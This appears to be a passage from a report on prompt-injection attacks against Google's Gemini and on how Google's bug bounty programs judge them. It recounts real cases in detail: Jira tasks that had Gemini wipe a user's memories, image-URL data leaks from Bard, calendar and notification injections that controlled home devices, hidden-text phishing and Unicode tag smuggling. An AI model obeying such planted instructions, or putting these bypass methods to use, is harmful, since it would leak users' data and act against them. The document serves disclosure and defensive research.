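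Most of the injections found were not attempts at theft. Some were pranks that told AI assistants to change their tone. Some website owners wanted AI summaries to include extra context, and others wanted assistants to recommend their business over competitors. One site tried to lure AI visitors to a page that never finished loading.

A small number of injections aimed to steal data, but they were unsophisticated, and the example Google showed was the site author's own experiment. Several sites contained instructions for assistants to delete all the files on the user's computer, which Google thought unlikely to work. Google did not find significant use of advanced methods, such as the data theft prompts that security researchers had published in 2025. The malicious category grew by 32 percent between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google did not publish the number of malicious injections,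 so this could be a rise from a few dozen or from many thousands.

The survey also missed most social media and anything behind a login, because Common Crawl leaves them out. It therefore didn't cover the private emails, calendar invites or shared files an attacker would use to reach a particular Gemini user. The search could miss unusual wording too, and a careful attacker would avoid the best-known phrases. Google counted attempts but did not measure how many succeeded.

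The survey is good evidence that few people were planting sophisticated data theft injections on ordinary web pages in early 2026. It is much weaker evidence of how likely someone is to attack a Gemini user by email. Google expects attacks to become more common and more sophisticated. It thinks attackers had held back partly because injections were difficult and because compromised AI systems often failed to carry out malicious actions reliably, but some of that protection disappears as assistants improve.

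Google runs bounty programs to fix flaws before criminals exploit them, so even a complete survey would be a poor reason to pay less for a new technique. Nobody has a record of criminals using a method that a researcher has just discovered. Data on how often attackers use injections is more useful for deciding how much to spend on this type of flaw overall.

### The panel's discretion

The panel has some discretion under both pricing methods. Under the Abuse VRP, Google left the final amount to the panel, which could pay more for an unusually clever or severe finding. The panel could also decide that one report contained several bugs, or that several closely related reports deserved only one reward.

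Injections can be as hard to count as jailbreaks. Suppose the same hidden instruction makes Gemini leak data from an email, a calendar invite and a shared file. A researcher might count three flaws because Google may have to change three products, while the panel might count one because the same model follows the same instruction each time. At the AI VRP's maximum base reward for data exfiltration, three flaws would earn $45,000 and one would earn $15,000.

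Under the general VRP rules, Google will reconsider a reward amount if the researcher provides new information, such as a revised attack scenario or a second bug that makes the first more harmful. The panel can also add a standard $1,000 bonus at its discretion.

The few published figures suggest that typical rewards are well below the maximums. Google says researchers filed more than 70 reports and earned over $400,000 at an AI bugSWAT, an invitation-only hacking event it held in Tokyo in April 2025. That averages about $5,700 per report, including any that earned nothing. The event had its own rewards and took place before the AI VRP began, so the comparison is only rough.

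By October 2025, Google had paid researchers more than $430,000 for AI vulnerabilities, SecurityWeek reported at the launch of the AI VRP. It isn't clear whether this total includes rewards from the Tokyo event. If it does, all other AI reports in two years may have earned only a few tens of thousands of dollars combined.

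## Proving that an injection causes harm

Getting Gemini to obey an injection can be easier than proving that the injection causes harm. Behi describes doing both in *Google paid me $15,000 for this Prompt Injection bug*. Behi set up attacker and victim accounts in Jira, a tool that companies use to assign tasks. The attacker assigned the victim a task whose description contained instructions for Gemini. When the victim asked Gemini Enterprise to summarize their Jira tasks, it ignored the request and replied "I like GVRP", a reference to Google's bounty program.

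Behi now had a working indirect injection but no harm to report. Gemini Enterprise could send emails and change calendar events, but it typically asked the user first. After more testing, Behi found that Gemini would change its saved memories about the user without asking. A second task told Gemini to delete them. When the victim asked for another summary, Gemini replied "Done!", and the victim's list of memories was empty.

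Google paid $15,000 for the report. Behi had earned $1,337 for an earlier report about a malicious email that could alter Gemini's memory. Behi doesn't explain the difference. Google may have set the two rewards under different rules, since $15,000 is the AI VRP's maximum for a rogue action in a standard product and $1,337 appears on the old grid.

Under its general VRP rules, Google judges a report by the impact it demonstrates, not by what the flaw might make possible. Researchers often prove cross-site scripting by making a web page display a harmless pop-up box, but Google asks them to show what an attacker could do. Making the chatbot say "I like GVRP" similarly shows that an injection works without showing that it can cause harm.

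Under the same rules, researchers should report a potential problem as soon as they find it and leave the panel to work out the worst case. That works well for a web bug, since Google's engineers can read the code and see how far an attacker could get. They can't tell from code which instructions Gemini will obey, so someone has to test them. A researcher who stops at the pop-up stage leaves much of that testing to Google.

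### The links of an exploit chain

An exploit chain for an indirect injection has roughly six steps, and Google tries to block each one. The defenses below come mostly from Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025), and the limits on combining tools come from *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026). The last column gives an interpretation of how Google's general standards of proof apply to injections.

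| Link | Google's defense | Evidence for a report |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery: the text reaches the victim | Gmail's filters for spam and phishing | The text arrives from a separate account, under stated settings |
| Reading: Gemini fetches the text | Classifiers that remove malicious content | An ordinary request makes Gemini fetch it |
| Obedience: Gemini follows the text | Training, and reminders to stick to the user's task | The number of successes in a stated number of attempts |
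| Action: Gemini calls a tool or sends data out | Limits on combining tools, blocked images, redacted links | Changed data in the victim's account, or the victim's data in the attacker's server log |
| Confirmation: nobody stops the action | Prompts that ask the user to approve risky actions | A recording of everything the victim sees and does |
| Harm: the victim loses something | Notices that tell users about blocked attacks | What the victim lost, and whether they could have noticed |

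Delivery can depend on the victim's settings. Google Calendar can add invitations from everyone, only from known senders, or only after the user responds by email. Nassi, Cohen and Yair, who attacked Gemini through calendar invitations in *Invitation Is All You Need!* (2025), think most people keep the default setting. They add that a spouse, boss or colleague may already be a known sender. This second argument is strong for stalking but weaker for mass attacks by strangers.

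Gemini may never read the planted instructions, even after they are delivered. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026), which breaks the calendar attack into stages, notes that a user's question about their events can activate the instructions but isn't guaranteed to. If Gemini does fetch them, a classifier (a model trained to recognize malicious instructions) may block the whole response or remove only the suspicious part.

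The action link usually takes the most ingenuity. To steal data, an attacker needs an outbound channel, some way for the data to leave the conversation. The web address of an image can serve as one, as in the earlier example of a shared Drive document. Google says Gemini removes suspicious links from its answers and no longer displays images from external addresses. But an attacker may have other channels. Tenable's *Gemini Browsing Tool* describes an injection that made Gemini visit a web address containing the user's saved information and location. Tenable, a security company, published this flaw and two others in Gemini in *The Trifecta* (2025), after Google had fixed all three.

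A report can fail even if Gemini follows the injected instructions exactly, if the attack has no way to send data out and doesn't change the user's account. In 2023, the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported that text planted in a Google Docs document could manipulate the writing assistant's output. Google closed the report as "Won't Fix (Intended Behavior)", according to Tom's Hardware's *Google Docs AI Open to Prompt Injection Attacks*, and pointed to Docs' built-in protections. The attack could still deceive the user, which is the subject of a separate dispute.

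Confirmation prompts protect only the actions they cover, such as deleting a calendar event, which is Google's example. Behi succeeded by finding an action that Google had left out. If the model follows injected instructions, a good first step for a researcher is to list every action it takes without user confirmation.

Google's notices to users have a similar gap. They appear when a defense has stopped an attack, so they don't help the victim of an attack that succeeds. Nassi and colleagues recommend telling users about every action the assistant has completed, with a button to reverse it. This would let a user close a window that an attack had opened, but it wouldn't undo the leak of an email.

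The links also explain why a high success rate at one stage can mislead. If each probability assumes that the earlier links held, the chance that the whole chain works is

P = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄ × p₅ × p₆

A video of Gemini obeying a malicious invitation doesn't show how often the attack would succeed. Suppose Gemini obeys 80 percent of the time it reads such an invitation, but fetches it half the time, and the user approves the action one time in ten. The attack then succeeds at most 4 percent of the time.

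### The 2023 leaks from Bard

In September 2023, Google connected Bard, now the Gemini app, to Gmail, Docs and Drive. Within 24 hours, Rehberger, Joseph Thacker and Kai Greshake showed that an attacker could use a shared document to steal a user's conversation, according to Singh's *How a Prompt Injection Vulnerability Led to Data Exfiltration*.

*Hacking Google Bard*, Rehberger's own account on Embrace the Red, covers every step from injection to harm. The attacker shares a document containing instructions for Bard with the victim. When the victim brings the document into a chat, Bard follows the instructions and puts the opening words of the conversation into the address of an image. The victim's browser loads the image, and the words appear in a log that the attacker controls. Google had restricted which sites could supply images, but the approved list included some of its own domains,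 and Rehberger found a Google service on one of them that could receive the data.

Rehberger reported the leak on 19 September 2023. Google confirmed the fix on 19 October, after he asked about it, and let him demonstrate the attack at a conference. He doesn't mention a reward in his account. He wasn't sure what Google had changed, because Bard still displayed images and the list of approved sites was the same. He guessed that Google had added a filter to keep data out of image addresses.

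Thacker was also competing with Justin Gardner and Roni Carta in a Google bugSWAT event for language models, which began in Las Vegas that summer and was extended to the end of September. In *We Hacked Google A.I. for $50,000*, Carta (2024) describes how they leaked the latest email in an inbox through Bard, again using an image. They had first considered a link, but Carta thought a click was "a bit too much user interaction". They had to get around Google's list of approved sites, which blocked their first attempt, and Bard's refusal of the next ones.

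The researchers developed the attack by typing instructions into Bard themselves. This is a sensible way to look for an outbound channel because it skips two steps an attacker would still need, which are delivering the instructions and getting Bard to read them.

Part of the $50,000 in Carta's title was for an ordinary permission flaw in Bard rather than prompt injection. Thacker found that if a user put the internal file path of someone else's picture in their own request, Bard would describe the picture and could read any text in it. To prove this, he uploaded a picture as one user and requested it as another, as Behi later did with Jira tasks.

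Carta and Thacker also found that a request with a million copies of one element kept a Google Cloud server busy for 109 seconds. They got Google's permission before testing at that scale, and earned $1,000 plus a $5,000 bonus for the event's coolest bug. They earned another $1,000 after Thacker asked how Google signed certain requests and an engineer checked the source code and found that the signing key was a sentence written into it. Some engineers objected that no outsider could exploit this. A researcher working alone could not have proved the flaw, so the standard of proof at a live event may be quite different from that for an ordinary report.

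The three returned for a later bugSWAT in Las Vegas, where they won the most valuable hacker award and leaked part of Gemini's source code (Carta, 2025, *We hacked Google’s A.I Gemini and leaked its source code*).

### The calendar invitation study

On 22 February 2025, Nassi and colleagues reported a much wider set of attacks, with 14 outcomes across three Gemini-powered assistants: the web app, the mobile app and Google Assistant. In a typical demonstration, the attacker sent an invitation with instructions in its title. When the victim asked Gemini about upcoming events and then thanked it for the answer, Gemini opened the windows of the victim's apartment. Other invitations switched on a boiler, deleted an event, or started a Zoom call that streamed the victim's video. The attacks that opened other apps worked only on Android. The researchers used only their own Gemini accounts.

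They rated the danger by adapting a standard for assessing cyber threats to cars. The impact of an attack is its worst score on four scales: financial, operational, safety and privacy. On the financial scale, a loss under $100 is minor and one over $10,000 is critical. Likelihood is the average of six scores from 0 to 3. Five cover the attacker's equipment, expertise, window of opportunity, prior knowledge and preparation time, and the sixth covers what the victim has to do.

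By these definitions, a typical calendar attack scores 3 for equipment because a laptop is enough, 2 for expertise, 3 for opportunity, 2 for knowledge because the attacker needs an email address, 3 for preparation and 2 for the victim's part. The average is 2.5, just above the 2.4 needed for "very likely". A grid then combines impact and likelihood into a risk rating. The researchers rated each outcome twice, the second time assuming a set of defenses that they recommended:

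| Outcome | Risk without defenses | Risk with defenses |
|---|---|---|
| Streaming the victim's video, opening windows, leaking emails, spreading a worm | Critical | Medium |
| Leaking meetings, phishing | Very high | Medium |
| Offensive content, switching on a boiler, switching lights, finding the victim's location | High | Low |
| Spam, deleting events, downloading a file | Medium | Very low |
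| Disinformation | Low | Very low |

Nassi and colleagues say that 73 percent of the threats are rated high or worse, although ten out of 14 is 71 percent. More importantly, they have less evidence for some outcomes than for others. They infer the phishing attack from a demonstration in which Gemini recommended a Kickstarter project with a link, and the worm (an attack that spreads itself to the victim's contacts) from the email leak. For disinformation they rely on Rehberger's earlier work. The email leak sent out the subject line of one email. An attacker could plausibly go further in each case, but Google will probably ask a researcher who wants the reward for a worm to demonstrate one in a controlled test.

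Averaging is also a questionable way to measure likelihood, because easy steps in an exploit chain don't make up for a hard one. Phishing scores 0 for user interaction, since the victim has to type in their own details, but its other scores still raise the average to "likely".

The ratings with defenses in place would change most easily. They are based on the assumption that an attacker would need specialist knowledge of AI, a cluster of powerful processors, details of how the defenses work and months of preparation. These requirements give an average score of 1.17, just under the limit of 1.2 for "unlikely". One more point on any scale would make the worst attacks "moderately likely" and raise their risk from medium to high.

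Google took the report seriously. It met the researchers online on 6 March and asked for 90 days to develop defenses. It then broadened its confirmation prompts, improved its detection of suspicious links and deployed classifiers against injections. It tested these defenses with the original attacks and many variations. In a response printed in the paper, Google called the scenarios "theoretical", even though it had received videos of them. It also credited the researchers with helping it "spot and shut down a novel prompt injection attack". The paper, published in August 2025, doesn't mention a reward.

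### Phone notifications and GeminiJack

Soon after the new defenses appeared, SafeBreach, the security company where Yair works, reported on 17 August 2025 that messages from apps such as WhatsApp, Slack and SMS could carry injections to Gemini's voice assistant. The victim only had to ask Gemini to read out their notifications.

SafeBreach's *Gemini's Secret Affair* (2026) reports that Google had fixed the earlier method of opening a window, which failed in every attempt. But Gemini would still act if it appeared to have asked for permission and the user had said yes. The new attack got the victim to say "yes" to a harmless question while Gemini took the answer as approval for something else. If an attack like this leaked data, the AI VRP's definition of data exfiltration leaves open whether the recorded "yes" would count as approval.

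With this method, SafeBreach again controlled home appliances and started a Zoom video stream. It also saved a false name for the user in Gemini's long-term memory, which the calendar attacks had not done. In another demonstration, it set up a daily task that read the user's recent messages. Gemini could also attribute a fake message to one of the victim's real contacts without the attacker knowing the contact's name.

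SafeBreach partly staged its demonstration of the Zoom attack by configuring the test phone to treat a local server as SafeBreach's own website. The server stood in for a trusted site under an attacker's control. SafeBreach disclosed this, and it is a fair way to avoid putting a malicious redirect on a public website, but a real attacker would still need to control a trusted site.

Google confirmed on 14 November 2025 that improvements to its classifier had stopped the attacks. SecurityWeek gives the same account of the disclosure and the fix. SafeBreach published the details on 3 June 2026 and did not mention a payment. The researcher found the gap by trial and error, which is evidence against the assumption that only a specialist with months to work could get past good defenses. However, Google's defenses were not identical to the set that Nassi and colleagues had rated.

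Google also accepted Noma Security's June 2025 report of GeminiJack, a "zero-click" flaw in Gemini Enterprise. Instructions in an ordinary shared document could leak corporate data, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Fixes Zero Click Gemini Enterprise Flaw That Exposed Corporate Data*. Noma showed the theft in a video, and the two companies had resolved the problem by November, SC Media reported.

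### Common failures of proof

Many weak reports describe injections that affect only the researcher's own session and therefore have no victim. Google bans testing on other people's accounts, but a researcher can still demonstrate an attack by using their own accounts for both the attacker and the victim. Google recommends using accounts created only for testing, because it may disable them and can't guarantee that it will restore them.

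A researcher with two accounts can put a made-up secret in the victim's account and show it arriving at the attacker's server. This also rules out hallucination, since Gemini can output a false confirmation that it deleted or sent something, and it can invent a plausible email. Behi checked the list of memories rather than relying on the word "Done!"

Other reports describe attacks that require too much of the victim. Google's example of an exceedingly unlikely interaction is a user who types attack code into Google Maps by hand and then double-clicks an error message. At the other extreme, the victim of Nassi and colleagues' invitation attack only has to ask an assistant about today's meetings. They call it a "1/2-click" attack because the victim must do something, but it is something people do several times a day. The best evidence that an interaction is likely is a list of the victim's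 steps, with the reason they would take each one anyway.

Google can accept a report even if the attack requires an awkward step from the victim. In August 2023, Rehberger reported a data leak in Vertex AI, Google Cloud's platform for building AI applications, that required the victim to paste untrusted text into a prompt. Google accepted the report 22 minutes after he submitted it, rated it high impact but low likelihood, and paid a reward in September, according to Embrace the Red's *Google Cloud Vertex AI*. Rehberger thought the rating made sense. On the Abuse VRP's grid, that rating corresponds to $1,337.

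Results that do not repeat are the hardest to defend, because Google reproduces each new vulnerability before assigning it to a team. A recording of one success proves that an attack is possible but is almost no evidence of how often it works. At the usual 95 percent confidence level, the true success rate could be as low as 2.5 percent after one success in one attempt, while ten successes in ten attempts would put it above about 69 percent. Each attempt should start in a new conversation, because earlier messages and saved memories can affect the answer.

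Rehberger joked that his Bard document had taken ten tries to get right. Failures like those, while a researcher is still looking for the wording, don't count against the finished attack. An honest report includes any failures with the final wording, because those do count.

An attack can also stop working between the report and the review. Google can make quick fixes by changing a configuration, without retraining a model, and Gavish explains that Google also creates many variants of newly discovered attacks to train its defenses. A fix prompted by someone else's report could therefore disable a researcher's injection before an engineer tries it. A dated recording, the app version and the exact settings would at least show that the attack once worked.

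## Disputes over injections that only deceive the user

Some injections let an attacker control what Gemini tells a victim but do nothing else. Google usually refuses to treat them as security bugs, as it did with Rehberger's 2023 report about Google Docs. The best-documented later cases come from HiddenLayer, Mozilla's 0din program and FireTail.

### HiddenLayer's Workspace reports

Martin and Yeung (2024), researchers at the AI security company HiddenLayer, describe emailing themselves instructions for Gemini in *New Gemini for Workspace Vulnerability Enabling Phishing & Content Manipulation*. The first email made the assistant in Gmail's side panel call the user "Admiral Clucken", squawk like a chicken and recite a poem. The second email contained instructions in white text that took effect when the user asked about their itinerary in Cancun. Gemini then warned that someone had the user's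 password and told them to reset it at a web address that resembled Google's but had zeros in place of the letter o.

They also hid instructions in the speaker notes of a Google Slides presentation. Gemini's summary became a five-line poem whose lines began with the words "never gonna give you up". Gemini in Slides writes a summary as soon as the user opens the side panel, so the victim doesn't have to ask for one.

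In the attack on Google Drive, a document containing an injection changed Gemini's summary of a different document, which was a rant about bananas. Gemini searches a user's Drive for relevant files before it answers, and it had picked up the malicious file along with the right one. When Martin and Yeung shared the malicious file with a second account that had no banana document, Gemini replied that it could find nothing about bananas. The injection worked on that account only after they gave the shared file a name that mentioned bananas, so a real attacker would need some idea of what the victim was going to ask.

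Google declined to track the Gmail report as a security issue and closed it as "Won't Fix (Intended Behavior)". It gave the Slides report the same classification and said it already knew about the problem.

The refusals roughly fit the rules Google had published in 2023. The injections didn't change the victim's account, but they weren't jailbreaks in a user's own session either. HiddenLayer's best argument would have been that Google's rules accepted reports of injections into tools used to make decisions that directly affect users. Someone who reads a warning about their password does make a decision based on it, but if that were enough, almost any false answer would qualify.

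"Intended behavior" is still a strange description, because Google's help page for Workspace users defines prompt injection as an attempt to get an "unintended or harmful response" from an AI tool. Google presumably meant that Gemini is supposed to read the email and use its contents, not that it should send people to fake password pages.

### The email summaries reported to 0din

0din is Mozilla's bug bounty program for generative AI, and it accepts reports about other companies' models. In July 2025, its manager described an attack much like HiddenLayer's in *Phishing For Gemini* (Figueroa, 2025). An email contained an instruction in white text with a font size of zero, inside a made-up "Admin" tag. When the recipient clicked "Summarize this email", Gemini ended its summary with a warning that the recipient's Gmail password had been compromised, along with a phone number to call.

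A researcher whom Android Authority identifies as blurrylogic found the attack. SecurityWeek's *Google Gemini Tricked Into Showing Phishing Message Hidden in Email* wrongly credited Figueroa. Startup Daily's *Scammers can now use Google Gemini for phishing as pretend AI* reports that its writer soon got the attack to work too, and could make the summaries include links to active phishing sites, so the victim would not have to make a phone call.

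0din rated the risk as moderate because an attacker could send the email in bulk, but each recipient would have to ask for a summary and believe it. Google does not appear to have publicly classified the finding under its bounty rules, so it isn't a documented refusal like HiddenLayer's. Google told the press it was strengthening its defenses and had seen no evidence of anyone using the attack, according to TechBriefly (2025). It also said it keeps adding to a collection of malicious prompts and trains its models to resist them, Android Authority reported.

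Google was working on defenses against a kind of attack that it had called intended behavior the year before. A "won't fix" decision applies to one report and doesn't mean that Google's engineers are ignoring the problem.

Figueroa proposed that Google remove invisible text before Gemini reads an email, and that it visually separate Gemini's words from material taken from the source. The first measure would stop this email but not a slightly different one. Dennis Xu, an analyst at the research company Gartner, asked IT Brew (2025) what would happen if an attacker used gray text instead of white, or put a visible command in a 20-page email. The second measure seems more promising because it doesn't depend on how the attacker hides the command. If Gemini marked the password warning as text from the email, the recipient would have a reason to doubt it. However, Gemini would have to identify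 which of its words came from the email, and an injection works by causing it to get this wrong.

### FireTail's invisible characters

FireTail, a company that sells monitoring for AI systems, used a better hiding place in Unicode, the standard computers use to store text as numbers. One block of Unicode, called tags, contains a copy of every ordinary English letter, digit and punctuation mark. The letter A is 41 in hexadecimal, for example, and its copy is E0041. Most programs don't display these copies, but language models can often read them as normal text. Embrace The Red's *ASCII Smuggling and Hidden Prompt Instructions* described the technique in early 2024, so it was already well known when FireTail's Viktor Markopoulos tried it on current assistants.

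In the basic test, the visible prompt was a request for five random words. A second instruction, in invisible characters, was to print "FireTail" instead, and Gemini did. Cyber Security News' *ASCII Smuggling Attack Gemini* reports that Grok and DeepSeek were vulnerable too, while ChatGPT, Copilot and Claude appeared to remove the characters. This suggests that a defense was practical, but it doesn't show that those three were safer against injections in general, since they might still have followed instructions in white text in an email.

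The basic test had no victim, because Markopoulos typed both instructions, so he moved the invisible text into calendar invitations. In his account, posted under the name vict0ni, the victim's calendar shows an event called "Meeting", and Gemini reads out "Meeting. It is optional." He could also replace the description, the link and the organizer. One invitation made Gemini say that Barack Obama had organized a meeting in London about top secret information. The hidden text instructed Gemini not to mention Markopoulos, who had sent the invitation.

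The victim didn't have to accept the invitation but did have to ask Gemini about it. Anyone who then opened the event in Google Calendar would have seen the real details. A more believable version could still work well, because someone who asks Gemini for the link to their next meeting while walking to their desk has little reason to check who sent it.

FireTail reported the problem to Google on 18 September 2025, 18 days before Google announced the AI VRP. Google took no action. It replied that the issue "can only result in social engineering" (tricking people rather than breaking into their computers) and that fixing it "would not make our users less prone to such attacks", as quoted in BGR's *Google Has No Plans To Fix This Terrifying Gemini Security Vulnerability*. FireTail then published its findings.

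Google does not appear to have announced a fix since then or reopened the report. FireTail's *Peek-A-Boo! 🫣 Emoji Smuggling and Modern LLMs* (2026) describes a later test on Gemini that used different invisible characters, which normally control how an emoji looks. Gemini detected something unusual in a smiley but couldn't decode the hidden word without help. It followed hidden commands only after the testers explained in the prompt how to decode them. Grok also followed them, on the second attempt, but ChatGPT, Claude, DeepSeek and Meta's assistant did not.

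This attack is much weaker than the calendar attack because someone has to give Gemini the decoding instructions in readable text. The emoji test also doesn't show whether Gemini still reads tag characters, which Google could have started removing without telling anyone.

Removing the Unicode tags would be fairly easy. They have few legitimate uses, although a filter would have to spare the flag emoji of England, Scotland and Wales, which contain them. *Defending LLM applications against Unicode character smuggling* (Dranch), from Amazon's cloud division, treats the tags as a security concern for anyone who builds an application on a language model. BGR quotes Amazon's engineers as calling protective measures "fundamental components" of critical applications.

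*ASCII smuggling crosses over from AI prompt injection to phishing evasion* (Kochavi and Wolstencroft, 2026), a post on Microsoft's security blog, reports that attackers now also put the characters in phishing emails to disguise words from email filters. These attacks target the filters, not an AI assistant, so they aren't evidence that anyone has attacked Gemini users this way. But they give email providers a second reason to remove the characters.

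### What the headlines added

Some of the coverage described attacks that nobody had demonstrated. The headline of Android Authority's *Google says it won't fix Gemini security flaw* (2025) added that the flaw "could send your sensitive info to a stranger". The article explains that a hidden prompt could tell Gemini to search the victim's inbox, but in the demonstration it describes, Gemini recommended a malicious website for a discounted phone. Cyber Security News wrote that the calendar attack gave the attacker "covert access to calendar data", but the attacker had only put false details into an invitation that he himself had sent. OECD's *Google Gemini AI Vulnerable to ASCII Smuggling Attacks, No Fix Planned* (2025), an AI-generated summary on its incident monitor, also mentions potential data breaches.

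Data theft is a plausible concern, because invisible characters can carry any instruction, including one to leak an email, and researchers had leaked emails from Google's assistant before. But the attacker would also need a way to send the data out, and FireTail didn't show one. If it had, the finding might have qualified as sensitive data exfiltration, and Google could not have replied that it only led to social engineering.

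The 0din case had the same problem on a smaller scale. Security Boulevard's *Google Gemini AI Flaw Could Lead to Gmail Compromise, Phishing* (2025) says the flaw could put Gmail's two billion users at risk, but the attack works only on people who have Gemini in their Gmail and ask it to summarize the malicious email. The headline is defensible, since a victim who reads out their password over the phone may well lose their account.

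Reporters also attribute statements to Google that do not appear in the published sentences from its reply. TechRadar's *Google says it won't fix this potentially concerning Gemini security issue* reports the company as saying that responsibility falls on the end user. The published sentences instead make a claim about what a fix would achieve, which is easier to test.

FireTail had something to gain from alarming coverage. It built a product feature to detect ASCII smuggling, and its post about emoji ends with an offer of a 14-day trial. HiddenLayer also sells AI security. These interests are a reason to be cautious about strong wording, such as Markopoulos calling Gemini's access to Workspace "the holy grail for this attack", but they give little reason to doubt the companies' screenshots. Anyone with two Google accounts could have tested the same emails and invitations, as Startup Daily's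 writer tested 0din's attack.

### Google's argument

In December 2023, Weinz, Schröer and Apruzzese, in *Hey Google, Remind me to be Phished*, reported that an email with "Action Required" in its subject line could make Google Assistant show a notification on the recipient's phone saying that a task was due the next day. Tapping the notification opened the email. Google at first told them that the report was "likely actionable" and raised its priority. On 11 January 2024, it closed the report as intended behavior, using the same two phrases about social engineering that it sent FireTail 20 months later.

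The policy also applies outside AI. In April 2026 a user complained that Google's link-sharing service responded differently to automated scanners and to people, and that this helped phishing links get past the scanners. In its refusal, quoted by dragoangel (2026) in *share.google returns HTTP 200 for HEAD but 301 for GET*, Google explained that the VRP focuses on technical flaws that directly endanger the confidentiality or integrity of user data. Google said it had found that fixing things that only help with social engineering "doesn't significantly reduce our users' overall vulnerability to such attacks".

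The full argument is roughly that the injection does no harm by itself, because the victim still has to believe the message and then call the number or type in the password. An attacker can already put the same lie in an ordinary email. If Google blocks one way of delivering it, the attacker will use another, and about as many people will fall for it. By this reasoning, Google should spend its effort on detecting phishing in general.

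This is a strong argument. Weinz and colleagues, whose report Google had refused, respected the decision and accepted that preventing every possible use of Android for phishing might make Android unusable, but they thought Google should at least tell users about the risk. The argument also explains why Google treats SafeBreach's notification attack differently. That attack also depended on fooling the user, but the user's "yes" made Gemini open windows and start video calls, which no ordinary email can do.

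### The assistant's authority

The researchers reply that a lie from Gemini is harder to spot than a lie in an email. A phishing email has a sender, an address and often some odd phrasing, and many people have learned to check these. In the 0din attack, the visible email can look ordinary. The warning appears in Google's own interface as part of Gemini's response, with nothing to show that a stranger wrote it. People also use summaries to avoid reading the original, where they might have noticed a problem.

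Google has answered a similar objection about open redirectors, which are links on a trusted site that forward visitors to any address the attacker chooses. Some people worry that users will hover over such a link, see a trusted name and click. Google's *Open redirectors* answers that the text shown when someone hovers over a link isn't a reliable security indicator anyway. Google could say the same about Gemini's summaries, and Figueroa recommends teaching users that a summary is not an authoritative security alert. But the comparison is limited, because Google doesn't encourage anyone to trust hover text, whereas it offers Gemini to people as a way to find out what their emails say.

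People may also ask an assistant directly whether something is safe. In December 2025, LayerX, another security company, built a web page with instructions that were visible to visitors but not to an assistant reading the page's code. Following them would have given an attacker control of the visitor's computer. LayerX asked 11 assistants, including Gemini, ChatGPT and Claude, whether the page was safe, and all of them said it posed no security concern. The page contained no instructions for the assistant, so this was not a prompt injection, but it shows how an assistant can make a trick more convincing to someone who checks first.

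Nobody in these disputes has published the numbers needed to test Google's argument for email summaries. Suppose an attacker emails 10,000 people. If one in ten asks Gemini for a summary and the injection works 80 percent of the time, 800 people see the fake warning. An ordinary phishing email with the same lie would reach all 10,000 if no filter stopped it. The injection would fool more people only if recipients believed Gemini more than 12.5 times as often as the email.

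Now suppose that Gmail's filters stop nine out of ten ordinary phishing emails but let through the email with hidden text. The ordinary phishing email then reaches 1,000 people, and Gemini needs to be only 1.25 times as convincing to fool as many. Figueroa says that spam filters detect only harmless prose in the malicious email, but gives no measurements, and a filter can also look for hidden text. Google knows how often its filters catch such emails and how many people use the summary button, so it could test its claim that a fix would make no difference. Publishing the result would answer researchers much better than a stock reply.

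The researchers have the better case when an attack targets one person, because the attacker gains Gemini's authority and loses almost nothing. For example, the attacker may know that a manager has Gemini summarize everything, and may care only about that manager.

### The phishing enablement category

Under the AI VRP's phishing enablement category, Google pays for some findings that only help an attacker deceive people. All three cases predate that category, but they are a good test of what it covers. The answers below are an interpretation of the category's published wording.

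| Condition | Email summaries (HiddenLayer, 0din) | Calendar invitations (FireTail) |
|---|---|---|
| The attack reaches another user | Yes | Yes |
| It appears on a Google-branded site | Yes, in Gmail | Yes, in Gemini's answer |
| It persists | Arguably: the email stays, but Gemini writes each summary afresh | Arguably, for the same reason |
| It injects HTML | No, Gemini only repeats text | No |
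| No warning says that a user wrote the content | Probably met | Probably met |
| It is convincing | Plausibly | Not with Barack Obama, but perhaps with a colleague's name |

There is a reasonable case for requiring HTML. It lets an attacker put a working sign-in form on a real Google page and send the victim's password straight to themselves. With only text, the attacker has to direct the victim elsewhere. If that is a fake website, the browser may block it, or a password manager may refuse to fill in the password. But those protections don't help someone who calls a phone number, and 0din's demonstration used only a phone number.

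The category also weakens the stock reply that these injections can only result in social engineering. The same is true of a fake sign-in box on a Google page, since the victim still has to be fooled into typing a password. Google pays for reports of such boxes, presumably because people trust what they see on Google's sites. In 2025, scammers exploited that trust by building phishing pages with Google Sites, which hosts users' pages on a google.com address. When a developer named Johnson reported this, Google answered that the features were working as intended, according to CryptoSlate's *Phishing scammers now exploiting Google’s infrastructure to target crypto users*. Johnson thought that hosting users' content on google.com was a bad idea. A lie probably gains similar credibility when it comes from Google's assistant.

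A better reason for the distinction is that an engineer can usually find and fix an HTML injection, whereas paying for every false sentence that Gemini repeats would raise the same counting problem as paying for jailbreaks. But Google could avoid this problem by paying once for each new way of hiding text from the user. By 2025, a report of white text would have earned nothing. The invisible characters could have been fixed with a few lines of code, and a report of them might have earned a small reward unless Google could show that it already knew Gemini read them.

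## Disputes over known issues and accepted risks

In some reports that Google refuses or rates as minor, the injection does more than mislead the user. It changes saved data, steals files or runs an attacker's commands on a developer's computer. Google has answered that the attack is unlikely, that it already knows about the weakness, or that the risk comes with the feature. Google and the researchers usually agree that the attack works but disagree about who should bear the risk.

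### False memories in Gemini

By the time Johann Rehberger tested Gemini's long-term memory in late 2024, Google had trained Gemini not to change that memory solely on a document's instructions, according to Slashdot's *New Hack Uses Prompt Injection To Corrupt Gemini's Long-Term Memory*. Rehberger got around the training by delaying the change until the user's next message, as he explains in Embrace The Red's *Hacking Gemini's Memory with Prompt Injection and Delayed Tool Invocation*.

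Rehberger's test document was about Albert Einstein, but it also contained instructions for Gemini to save false facts if the user answered "yes", "sure" or "no". Gemini summarized the document and ended by offering to say more. When Rehberger replied, Gemini treated the reply as permission and recorded that he was 102 years old and believed the earth was flat. It then gave the false age when he asked how old he was.

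Rehberger reported this in December 2024 and published it in 2025. Google rated it as an abuse risk with low likelihood and low impact, which earned credit but no money on the grid then in use. In a statement that Slashdot quotes, Google said the attacker had to trick someone into summarizing a malicious document and then triggering the planted instruction. It also said that memory had "limited impact" on a user's session.

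The likelihood rating is easier to defend. The victim has to give Gemini the attacker's document, and Gemini shows a notice linking to the saved facts whenever it uses the memory tool. The planted instruction also appeared in the middle of the summary, where a careful reader could have seen it. The victim must also reply to Gemini, but that is hardly an obstacle because "no" works as well as "yes".

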